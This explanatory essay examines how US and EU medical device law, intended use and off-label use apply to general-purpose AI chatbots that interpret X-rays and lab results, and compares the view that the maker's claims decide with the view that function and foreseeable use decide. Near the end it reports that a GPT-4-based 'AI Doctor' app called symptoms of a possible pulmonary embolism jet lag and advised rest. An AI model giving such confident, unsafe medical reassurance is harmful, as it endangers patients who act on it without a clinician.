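# Intended use, off-label use and general-purpose AI chatbots that read scans and lab results

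## Medical devices, off-label use and chatbots that read test results

A medical device is a product, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Most countries require the maker to show that a device, or at least a risky one, does its stated job safely before selling it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the maker has shown this. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have mostly stayed outside this system because their makers sell them for open-ended conversation and work. But they also accept photographs and documents, and millions of people now ask them what a blood test or an X-ray means. Lawyers, regulators, doctors and AI companies disagree about who should be responsible when such a reading is wrong, starting with how to define a device.

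### Why the maker's intention matters

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its purpose. A flat wooden stick is a device when it is sold as a tongue depressor, even though the same stick sold for making ice lollies is not. Likewise, a program that displays pictures becomes a device when a company sells it to radiologists for finding tumours.

Regulating products by their stated purpose is practical because almost any object can serve a medical end, and nobody can test an object for every possible use. A stated purpose limits the testing to a particular disease, group of patients and kind of user. The drawback is that a maker can influence how its product is regulated by choosing its words, while the public uses the product for something the maker never claimed. In US law, the relevant purpose is the "intended use", which is judged by the maker's claims, design and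 conduct. In EU and UK law, it is the "intended purpose", which is tied more closely to the label, instructions and advertising. How far either test reaches beyond the maker's own words is contested.

### Off-label use

Once a drug or device is lawfully on the market, doctors may use it for purposes that its authorisation does not cover. This is called off-label use, and it is common. The FDA approved Ozempic, a brand of semaglutide, for type 2 diabetes in 2017. Patients on it lost weight, and doctors began prescribing it to people without diabetes who wanted to lose weight. Doctors could legally do this, but the manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, could not advertise Ozempic for weight loss. It had to run separate trials before the FDA approved a higher dose of semaglutide for that purpose in 2021, under the name Wegovy.

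Off-label use is tolerable because someone has already tested the product for at least one medical purpose, so its side effects and doses are known, and because a licensed professional who knows the patient decides to depart from the label. A chatbot that reads an X-ray may have neither safeguard. Strictly speaking, using a chatbot with no medical authorisation is not off-label use, since it has no label to depart from. A doctor who consults one is using a general-purpose product for a medical task, much like weighing out a drug on a kitchen scale.

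### One task or any task

Radiology software shows how regulation by purpose can work. In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that checks CT angiograms, which are scans of the blood vessels, for a single finding, a suspected blockage in a large artery of the brain. Such blockages cause severe strokes. When the program detects one, it sends an alert to a specialist's phone. Viz.ai tested it on 300 scans, comparing its output with the readings of two neuroradiologists. The authorisation covers only the alert, so a specialist still has to open the scan and decide. Many later products have reached the market by "clearance", in which the FDA finds a new device substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

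Nobody fixes in advance which diseases a general-purpose model should look for, or in which patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, a review from September 2026, separates general-purpose systems from specialist decision support and single-task imaging models because they differ in evidence base, clinical maturity and risk. It describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as designed mainly to generate and understand text. Yet a user can give any of them a chest X-ray, a photograph of a rash or a page of liver enzyme results from a patient of any age, and the model will usually answer.

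### Measuring a reading

Four numbers describe how well a test, a program or a radiologist detects a disease. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 10 of them have lung cancer. A program flags 9 of the 10 people with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it.

The program's sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it doesn't flag, is 891 out of 990, also 90%. A patient who has been flagged wants to know how likely the flag is to be correct, which is called the positive predictive value. The program raised 108 flags and 9 were correct, so this value is about 8%. The negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are correct, is 891 out of 892.

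Predictive value depends on how common the disease is among the people tested (its prevalence) as well as on the program:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The results are different if the same program reads the X-rays of 1,000 people whom doctors already suspect of having cancer, and 300 of them have it.

| | 10 in 1,000 have cancer | 300 in 1,000 have cancer |
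|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 9 | 270 |
| Cancers missed | 1 | 30 |
| False alarms | 99 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 79% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 95% |

The maker of a cleared product can specify the setting in which it tested the software, so it can estimate how likely a flag is to be correct there. A consumer chatbot receives X-rays from both worried healthy people and hospital patients, often with no indication of which. Even if its sensitivity and specificity were known and constant, the same warning ("this could be a tumour") would be a false alarm nine times in ten for the worried healthy people but correct most of the time for the hospital patients.

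Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should override it. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### What the companies sell, and for what

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health and opened a waitlist for it. The product is a separate area within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described it as an experience "designed for health and wellness". One advertised use, quoted in Health Tech World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026), was to "help you understand recent test results". According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*, the fine print stated that the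 product is not "intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". This disclaimer closely follows the wording of the statutory definition of a device, but negates it.

The difference between the two statements is small. Explaining a raised creatinine result to someone comes close to telling them that their kidneys may be failing.

OpenAI released the product widely on 23 July, with a new name and a different design. Testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the special area, so the company let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI offers to compare a new lab result with earlier ones and to summarise what has changed since the last appointment, "supporting, not replacing" professional care. It tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and urges them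 to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their provider. The July announcement does not repeat the January sentence about diagnosis and treatment. The omission proves little about OpenAI's legal position, since a company can keep such language in its terms of use, but it shows that the emphasis of a stated purpose can shift within half a year while the activity stays much the same.

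OpenAI also tests its models on health questions. Hundreds of physicians helped write realistic scenarios and scoring guides, which cover things such as accuracy, communication and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should. These tests measure the general quality of an answer. They do not give a detection rate for one condition on one kind of scan, which Viz.ai had to provide.

Anthropic began letting paying US subscribers connect lab results and health records to Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft introduced Copilot Health in March. Both companies say their products help people understand their records and prepare for appointments but do not replace a doctor. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to US providers. Fitt Insider's *Clinical AI Hits a Tipping Point* (2026) describes it as a tool for documentation, research and care workflows.

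### How many people use them

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. It found that 32% had asked chatbots about their health in the past year, 19% had used AI to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, and 13% had at some point uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. In KFF's June 2026 poll, 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

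The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and its figures are close to KFF's. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 20% to understand lab results. Neither organisation gives a separate figure for people who upload scans, so the number of X-rays uploaded to chatbots can only be guessed.

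The same Pew survey shows that using AI does not necessarily mean approving of it. In Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, though about half or more accepted AI analysing scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the result.

In a January 2026 survey reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, 84% of US consumers who use AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini. OpenAI says more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week.

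Clinicians' habits are harder to establish, because most surveys group all kinds of AI together. The most quoted figure, 81% of US physicians, comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It combines the 72% who had at least one AI application in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, and the association did not ask whether the tool was a general chatbot or a specialist product.

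A March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries gives separate figures for each AI tool. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that 83% used ChatGPT, 50% Gemini, 36% OpenEvidence (a chatbot that answers from the medical literature) and 32% the AI search in UpToDate, a clinical reference work. The ChatGPT figure may include the version for clinicians. EMARKETER, a market research firm, does not name the pollster.

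American data point the other way. A New York Times article excerpted by Currier (2026) cited a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly triple the share who used ChatGPT. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey with only 54 respondents, 28 used OpenEvidence and 4 used ChatGPT. Geography probably explains part of the gap, since six of the seven countries in the larger seven-country survey are outside the United States, OpenEvidence's home market. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly users there grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 13.9% of queries were about diagnosis.

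None of these surveys measures how many doctors show scans to a general chatbot. The main uses that EMARKETER lists involve text, such as reviewing guidelines and summarising trials. Doximity, a physician network that sells its own AI tools, found that 58% of the 3,151 members it surveyed would like AI to interpret images or test results, though its sample does not represent the profession.

### Three cases

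Three invented but ordinary situations differ in who chose the chatbot, who can check it and how many companies stand behind it.

A patient receives a blood test report and a chest X-ray through her hospital's website on a Friday evening, before her doctor has commented on either. In a KFF survey, 28% of AI health users said that getting results before they could discuss them was a major reason for turning to AI. She uploads both files to a consumer chatbot and asks whether anything is wrong and whether it can wait until Monday. One company trained the model and sells the chatbot, and its terms disclaim diagnosis. No clinician sees the answer. The laboratory has already measured the blood values and printed a normal range beside each one, but the chatbot must find any abnormality on the X-ray itself. Physicians seem to recognize this difference. In the American Medical Association's survey,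 43% sometimes or definitely wanted patients to use AI to interpret lab results, and 31% wanted the same for radiology reports and images.

A doctor on a night shift in a small emergency department copies one image from a head CT into the same chatbot and asks whether it shows a bleed. The radiologist will not report for another hour. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, a paper from November 2026, describes a similar practice, in which a clinician types a brief history into a consumer chatbot to check a management plan. The doctor has a licence, can examine the patient and can ignore the answer. But a head CT contains many cross-sections, and the chatbot has received only one of them, without the patient's record. The hospital did not supply the chatbot and may not know that anyone uses it.

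A clinic pays for an app that reads incoming lab reports and chest X-rays and drafts a note for the doctor on duty. The company that sells the app rents access to the general-purpose model behind the patient's chatbot, adds its own instructions, and decides what the doctor sees. It may advertise the app for detecting pneumonia or call it a writing aid. The model developer supplies the same model to thousands of other businesses and may never have examined this app. The clinic, as deployer, decides whether a doctor must look at each X-ray before the note goes into the record. The patient may not know that a chatbot's model was involved.

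## The view that the maker's stated purpose decides

In all three cases someone gives a radiologist's task to a chatbot, and in the first two the chatbot's terms disclaim diagnosis. Some lawyers think that settles the regulatory question. In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* (2023), Jesse Atkins of Gardner Law did not expect the FDA ever to regulate ChatGPT itself, because the technology is not meant for medicine. A similar product that a company sold to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment would be different, since the company would have chosen a medical purpose.

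On this view, a maker is responsible for the purposes it gives its product, and users are responsible for any other uses. Its defenders include lawyers for drug and device companies, and a former head of the FDA holds part of it. Most of them were writing about drugs, conventional devices or software for doctors, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to chatbots.

### Arguments for the view

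A company needs to know before it sells a product whether it must register with the FDA, run clinical tests and wait for permission. It controls what it says about the product but not how customers use it. If customers' behaviour decided the product's intended use, a company that had changed nothing could become subject to the rules for device manufacturers because several million people had started sending its chatbot photos of their blood tests. Klasmeier, in *FDA, Medical Communications, and Intended Use*, a 2023 law journal article, reports that manufacturers have asked the FDA for "clear, a priori standards" on what they may say about unapproved uses, so that fear of prosecution does not stop them from sharing accurate information. Klasmeier wrote the article while acting for an industry group.

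Some manufacturers make this a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment requires laws to give people fair warning of what they forbid, and a test based on "intent", which can be proved by any evidence, may not give that warning. The FDA answered in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, when it last revised its rule on intended use. It pointed out that courts judge intent every day and have repeatedly rejected claims that the Act is too vague, and that manufacturers had worked under much the same rule since 1952 with little difficulty. That is a good answer for a company selling a stent, but seventy years of practice with products that have a handful of uses gives less guidance to a company whose product will attempt almost any task.

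The freedom of medical practice is an older concern. Doctors often learn what a device is good for after it reaches the market, and off-label use is sometimes the standard of care. The FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* warns that if only authorised uses were allowed, medicine would have to fit "the procrustean bed of FDA-authorized labeling", because no agency could write instructions for every patient and clinical situation. The profession therefore has to help decide what devices are for. A doctor who finds a chatbot useful for checking a diagnosis could make the same argument.

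Another argument for this view is that regulation can limit access to useful tools. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, describes how makers of electronic medical records left analytical features out of their software to avoid costly and uncertain FDA review. Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argues that AI tools' ability to combine complex information "alone should not classify them as devices". He cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, yet giving them the chatbot did not significantly improve their decisions. He attributes part of this to the chatbot being separate from the patient's record, and fear of regulation tends to keep it separate. Commenters on the FDA's 2021 rule also worried that manufacturers would avoid building products with several uses if the FDA treated a product's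 design as evidence of its purpose.

But Gottlieb accepts only part of the view. His proposal covers tools that inform clinicians and leave the decision to them. The makers of these tools would still have to meet FDA criteria for design and validation and let the agency check performance after launch. A company could not avoid those conditions by saying that its product had no medical purpose.

### How US law finds a purpose

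Section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device to include articles intended for use against disease and articles intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. A chatbot that reads a scan does not affect the body directly, so the disease provision is the relevant one.

*Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), the regulation at 21 CFR 801.4, explains "intended" in terms of the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. This is the intent an outsider would infer from the evidence, whatever the company privately had in mind. A judge in one criminal trial told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information. Under the regulation, that information includes the company's statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company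 distributes it.

The FDA's position is broader than the view that the maker's stated purpose decides. One commenter on the 2021 rule argued that only promotional claims made in the marketplace should count. The FDA refused, noting that the statute uses "intended", not "claimed". Four Supreme Court justices had made the same point in a dissent in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), a case about cigarettes, and the majority left the question open. Lower courts have mostly sided with the agency. According to the Federal Register, very few decisions, if any, have excluded evidence because it was not promotional.

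In its pure form, the view is a proposal to change US law. A weaker form describes current practice fairly well, because claims are usually the clearest evidence of intended use and the easiest to prove. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026), a law firm's briefing for digital health companies, advises them to review labels, advertising and messages to users carefully, since these can determine whether software is a device.

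The 2021 revision made one concession to manufacturers. The old rule required a company to provide labelling for an unapproved use once it knew that people were using its product that way. Read literally, the rule could create new legal duties for a company that merely learned doctors were prescribing its product off-label. In 2017 the FDA issued a replacement that referred to the "totality of the evidence", but industry groups petitioned against it and it never took effect. The 2021 version dropped the old requirement and added that a firm does not intend a new use of an authorised or exempt device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way. Some commenters wanted "solely" removed, but the FDA kept it, so knowledge can still count alongside other evidence.

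### Why chatbots are not used off-label

A doctor who shows a CT image to ChatGPT differs from one who prescribes Ozempic for weight loss because a chatbot has no label to depart from. The law protects the Ozempic prescription, and two provisions offer similar protection for the use of devices, but neither was written for a product that has never been a device.

Section 1006 of the Act, which Congress added in 1997, protects practitioners. According to the United States Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the Act limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device" to a patient for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The section does not cover a chatbot that is not a device, or one that needed authorisation and never received it, since such a device is not legally marketed. The case is less clear for a device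 that the FDA has openly chosen not to regulate. When a patient uploads her own X-ray, no practitioner is involved, so the section does not apply.

This gap matters less to the doctor than it may seem, because if the chatbot is not a device, the Act's device provisions do not restrict her use of it and she needs no protection from them. Her duties come from her licence and negligence law. But she cannot treat section 1006 as a sign that Congress considered and approved this kind of use.

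The 2021 sentence about knowledge protects the manufacturer only if the device is approved, cleared, otherwise authorised or exempt from premarket notification, and only for use by health care providers. In a Federal Register footnote, the FDA states that its position does not extend to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use". The accompanying definitions put products marketed for non-medical purposes, such as cosmetics and conventional foods, in this unprotected group. A general-purpose chatbot also belongs there. Even if the chatbot had an authorised medical function, the sentence would not cover the manufacturer's knowledge that patients upload their own scans.

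So OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot rely on this sentence when they learn that people use their chatbots to read X-rays. To treat the chatbots as devices, the FDA would still have to show objective intent, but it could use the companies' knowledge as part of the proof. Somewhat oddly, a company that obtained clearance for a single medical function would gain some protection when doctors used that function for other purposes, while a company that never approached the FDA has none.

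### Reagents and laboratory equipment

The law's treatment of general-purpose articles is a closer precedent. Hospitals use chemical reagents and laboratory equipment whose makers sell the same goods to universities and paint factories. Under 21 CFR 807.65(c), in eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*, these makers do not have to register with the FDA as device manufacturers. Under a separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General purpose laboratory equipment labeled or promoted for a specific medical use*, general equipment becomes a device, though one in the lowest risk class, once a company labels or promotes it for a specific medical use, such as preparing human specimens for a particular test.

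This exemption illustrates the view, since hospital staff use the same object either way and the maker's promotion changes its legal status. As a precedent for chatbots, though, it has two weaknesses. First, it only releases the maker from registration and does not declare that the article is not a device. Second, it applies only if the maker does not label or promote the article for medical uses and the article's uses are "generally known by persons trained in their use". A laboratory technician knows what a reagent does and how it fails, but nobody has comparable training in when a chatbot misreads a chest X-ray, and most of the people who ask it to read one have no medical training.

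### Free speech

The First Amendment arguments concern what companies say about their products. The cases below did not address the separate question of whether a chatbot's answer to a patient is protected speech.

Klasmeier starts from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects speech that aids pharmaceutical marketing. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012) and *Amarin Pharma v. FDA* (2015), federal courts in New York then rejected government attempts to suppress speech about off-label uses of approved drugs. Klasmeier argues that the 2021 rule threatens this protection because even accurate scientific statements can be evidence of an unapproved intended use and so expose a company to prosecution.

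The FDA replies that using speech as evidence differs from banning it. The law often uses speech this way. A hollow piece of glass with a bowl on the end is drug paraphernalia only if someone intends it for drugs, and a car comes under aviation rules only if someone intends it to fly. In both cases, the person's own words may prove the intent. Several appeals courts have accepted this reasoning for the FDA's premarket rules. In 2016 the court that decided *Caronia* confirmed that its ruling had left the government free to use promotional speech as evidence.

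The successful free-speech cases also concerned products that were already lawfully on the market. *United States v. Caputo* (2008) concerned a hospital steriliser that lacked FDA authorisation. The court saw no need to decide whether the claims about it were protected, because there was "no lawful activity for speech to promote". A company advertising an unauthorised scan reader would be in the same position as Caputo.

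Free speech concerns also fit awkwardly with the rest of the view. If only a company's claims can make its product a device, regulation depends entirely on speech. A company that explains candidly what its chatbot can do with a lab report takes on legal duties that a competitor with the same software and a vaguer website avoids. Evidence about design and use raises fewer First Amendment problems because, according to the Federal Register, it typically does not involve speech.

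### The exclusion for decision support software

Congress gave some medical software a firmer basis for staying unregulated. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and its paragraph (1)(E) removes certain clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
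2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not legally binding. It counts X-rays, CT scans and dermatology photographs as medical images. It also counts pictures taken for other reasons if the software analyses them for a medical purpose, so a holiday photograph showing a suspicious mole can qualify.

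Lab results are different, because a potassium level in a patient's record is medical information, although the electrical signal the laboratory machine calculated it from is not. Repeated measurements can amount to a "pattern", which rules the software out. The FDA's example is software that analyses troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack. But the FDA accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel and suggests options for intravenous fluids, and it acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements.

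The table applies the criteria to the main uses in this debate, assuming that the maker intends each use. A use the maker does not intend would not need the exclusion.

| | A clinician asks | A patient asks |
|---|---|---|
| About a scan | Not covered: the software analyses a medical image | Not covered: the software analyses a medical image and advises a patient |
| About a lab result | Possibly covered: a reported value is medical information, but the clinician must have the time and the means to check the reasoning | Not covered: the software advises a patient |

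Only one of the four uses can qualify, and a general chatbot would have difficulty qualifying even there. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions because a clinician has little time to review the basis of the advice. Software that assesses a patient's risk of digoxin poisoning from a blood level and recommends an antidote is a device for this reason, among others. The agency also recommends that makers describe the data and clinical studies behind their software. One of its examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, is still a device, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the advice. A chatbot that cites a published guideline for a raised potassium level may come closer to what the FDA wants than one that answers only from its training, although the FDA allows makers to meet the criterion in other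 ways.

A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so a doctor can paste it into a chatbot and stay in the lower left cell of the table. Pasting the image itself moves her to the upper left cell.

### Relying on no intent, or on no enforcement

For the other three uses, a maker has two ways to avoid device regulation. It can argue that its chatbot has no medical purpose, so the chatbot doesn't meet the definition of a device and the exclusion is irrelevant. Or it can rely on enforcement discretion, where the FDA accepts that the law applies to a product but chooses not to enforce it.

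The January guidance extended this discretion to software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Under the 2022 version, such software had to offer a list. The product must still meet all the other criteria, so the change does not cover software that reads scans or is meant for patients. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA remains free to change its mind because it chose discretion over a new reading of the statute. Products that rely on this discretion are therefore in a less secure position than those that Congress excluded.

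The maker of a patient-facing product might instead claim that it is for wellness. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes software intended solely for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* shows that software linking a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of chronic disease already depends on enforcement discretion. Software that explains an abnormal liver test is further from lifestyle advice than either of these.

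FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, relaxed the agency's policy for wearable sensors, reversing the position the FDA had taken in a warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP. These sensors may now display blood pressure or glucose if they meet certain conditions. They may suggest seeing a professional, but may not call a reading abnormal or guide specific clinical action. The conditions apply to sensors, not to chatbots that read lab reports. If the FDA applied similar conditions to chatbots, the useful part of most answers would violate them, since patients usually want to know whether a result is abnormal and what to do about it.

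That leaves patient-facing chatbots without a clear policy. In its decision support guidance, the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device and refers readers to its older policies. According to the law firm Covington (2026), drafts preceding the 2022 version proposed enforcement discretion for some patient-facing tools, but neither final version included it. The 2026 guidance does not discuss AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as part of an effort to promote AI innovation. The agency planned to revise its policy on medical apps during the 2026 fiscal year, which could clarify when a symptom checker counts as a regulated device. Until the FDA clarifies this, a company whose chatbot explains lab results to patients has to argue that it has no medical intent or hope that the agency does not act.

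### The objection about disclaimers

On this view, a company could print "not for diagnosis" on a product that everyone uses for diagnosis. Similar disclaimers have repeatedly failed in court. In the 1980s a company sold cocaine substitutes as "incense", with the words "not for drug use", and the court treated them as drugs because "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". The operators of a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, were convicted after selling synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption" to customers they knew would smoke it. Another seller was convicted after offering the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only". A 1992 case applied the same reasoning to a device. A manufacturer of latex surgeons' gloves denied that it intended them for medical procedures, but its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for that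 use.

The FDA fears that a claims-only rule would make evasion easy. It cites a man who sold a cough-medicine ingredient for recreational use. Five of his customers died within four months. Commenters had suggested relying on food and supplement law, or on warnings issued after a product was on sale. The agency replied that those laws leave gaps, and that Congress required review before sale because acting afterwards does not prevent the first injuries.

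A defender can answer that these disclaimers were lies. Government purchasing offices don't buy surgeon's gloves for gardening, and the Duluth shop's customers were not using its products to scent their homes. A general chatbot, however, has many real uses, from writing letters to fixing code, and its maker can sincerely sell it for those. The FDA accepts that claims matter especially for some products. In one 1963 case, honey, which has no therapeutic effect, became a drug because its seller called it a panacea. A defender might add that if a maker's claims can turn an ordinary product into a medical one, a product sold without such claims should be able to stay ordinary.

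This reply works well for a chatbot that its maker never connects with health, but it is much weaker once the maker builds for medical use. The FDA gives the example of a stent sized for a use other than the one on its label, and it treats a suggestive name such as "CardioCalm" as possible evidence of intended use. "ChatGPT Health" is a vaguer name, but OpenAI also built connections to medical records, had physicians write its tests, and offers to compare a new lab result with earlier ones. A sentence in the terms of use does not cancel these facts about design and promotion. OpenAI also publishes the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health, so it can hardly claim not to know about the use. Its better argument is that explaining a result is different from diagnosing, but that argument rests on what the chatbot does and very little on the disclaimer.

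In the Federal Register, the FDA mentions software with a medical function that the maker has locked, which the agency may not review until the company wants to unlock it. A chatbot that answers questions about X-rays has that ability unlocked. A maker that wanted its stated purpose to be believed could have the chatbot refuse such questions, though this would turn away people who have no other help at the time. The main dispute between this view and the one that looks to function and foreseeable use is whether an available function should count against a maker that never advertised it.

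Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, pointed instead to 23andMe's home genetic tests in Bloomberg Law. Some people once argued that the tests were an information service outside the FDA's reach. The FDA decided it could regulate them, and Sharkey thinks it was right. Her comparison fits ChatGPT Health better than the plain chatbot, because 23andMe was selling tests.

### The view applied to the three cases

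The patient with the Friday evening results is using the chatbot to explain her blood tests and to read her X-ray, and this view treats the two tasks differently. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, OpenAI's own advertising suggests that explaining blood tests is an intended use, so the company must argue that this use falls short of diagnosis. The maker can more easily call reading the X-ray unintended, although that is the harder task because no laboratory has already done the measuring. If the maker's arguments succeed on both tasks, the chatbot is not a medical device and the patient bears the risk of trusting it, though her hospital may also have a duty to follow up results it released before the weekend.

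The emergency doctor bears most of the responsibility because she chose the tool, knows that it is not authorised to read a head CT, and can examine the patient. The device law on off-label use neither protects nor forbids what she does. If a company sold the chatbot for this purpose, the exclusion for decision support would not apply, because the software would be analysing an image in an emergency. Defenders of medical freedom would leave the choice to her, as they would with any other unproven aid. Their argument usually assumes that the profession learns from experience which uses work, but a doctor who consults a chatbot without the hospital's knowledge adds nothing to that shared experience.

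The view works best for the clinic's app, because the company has chosen a medical market. If it advertises the app for detecting pneumonia, the app is a device and the company must seek authorisation. Calling the app a writing aid would probably not change that. In its January guidance, the FDA says it will regulate software that analyses the image to produce a radiologist's findings, but will leave alone software that summarises those findings if it meets the other criteria. The app's notes on lab reports could still qualify for the exclusion, so one product could contain a regulated function and an unregulated one.

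Under 21 CFR 801.4, a seller that intends a product for different uses from those its supplier intended must provide the labelling for them. The rule is about labelling, but it suggests that the app company, rather than the developer whose model it rents, is responsible for the medical purpose. The developer is in the same position as a reagent supplier as long as it does not promote the model for reading scans. The clinic makes no claims about the app, so this view does not cover its decision about whether a doctor must check each X-ray.

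## The view that function and foreseeable use decide

Critics of that view start from what the software does. A chatbot that reads a patient's blood results and replies that her kidneys may be failing has done part of a doctor's job, and she may well act on the reply without having read the terms of service. If millions of people use it this way and the company knows, the critics think the company is supplying a diagnostic product and should have to show that it works.

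The view combines a claim about function with a claim about foreseeable use, and a product can meet one without meeting the other. The first claim is that software is a device if it turns a patient's data into a statement about that patient's disease, because that is what diagnostic devices do. The second is that a company is responsible for the uses it can predict, including those it never wanted. A blood pressure sensor is a device by function, even if nobody has bought it. Doctors weighing drugs on a kitchen scale doesn't change the scale's function, so only the claim about foreseeable use could make it a device.

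### The case for the view

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden, was an early advocate of this view. In remarks published by MEDICA, a medical trade fair, he called chatbots "unsafe tools when it comes to medical advice" because nobody could be certain of the quality or consistency of their answers. In a later review, *A future role for health applications of large language models*, his group wrote that the products' prospects depend on regulators enforcing safety standards.

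Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examine an app that reached the public without any such enforcement. A Hong Kong company offered the app, Health Tracker: BP Monitor, in Google's app store, and it had an estimated 5 million downloads by June 2024. Its "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4 and let users choose among five cartoon specialists. Users opening the app for the first time saw a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice. When a reviewer described chest pain, breathlessness and nausea after a long-haul flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. The physicians who assessed the answer said the user needed immediate care, since the symptoms fit a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal.

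This app was a device even if only the maker's claims count, because its developer called the chatbot a doctor. It stayed on sale because no one enforced the rules. But the danger came from its answer about the flight, and GPT-4 could give a similar answer to someone who asked it directly, without the app. In November 2024 Freyer and colleagues also found a tool in OpenAI's GPT Store that interpreted blood tests for laypeople. None of the 16 products they listed had approval as a device in the EU or the United States.

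*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's health law centre, applies similar reasoning to ChatGPT Health under US law. It argues that people will predictably ask about a lingering cough or a mole to avoid paying for a doctor's visit. OpenAI could have built the product to turn such questions away, so the article treats its failure to do so as part of the design and therefore as evidence of intent.

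The last step is the weakest. A company may leave a question unblocked because its filters are crude, or because it thinks a partial answer is better than none, and nearly every product permits uses that its maker doesn't want. The inference is more persuasive for a product built around medical records than for a chatbot that merely accepts photographs.

Another argument for this view concerns the consequences of not regulating. van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026) point out in *Emerging shadow health systems* that when a health chatbot falls outside device law, users have to judge its reliability themselves. Patients are badly placed to do this, particularly when the chatbot has access to their history and sounds confident. A doctor can correct a wrong answer at the next appointment, but people without a doctor use the chatbot as a substitute, so its errors go uncorrected among those least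 able to bear them.

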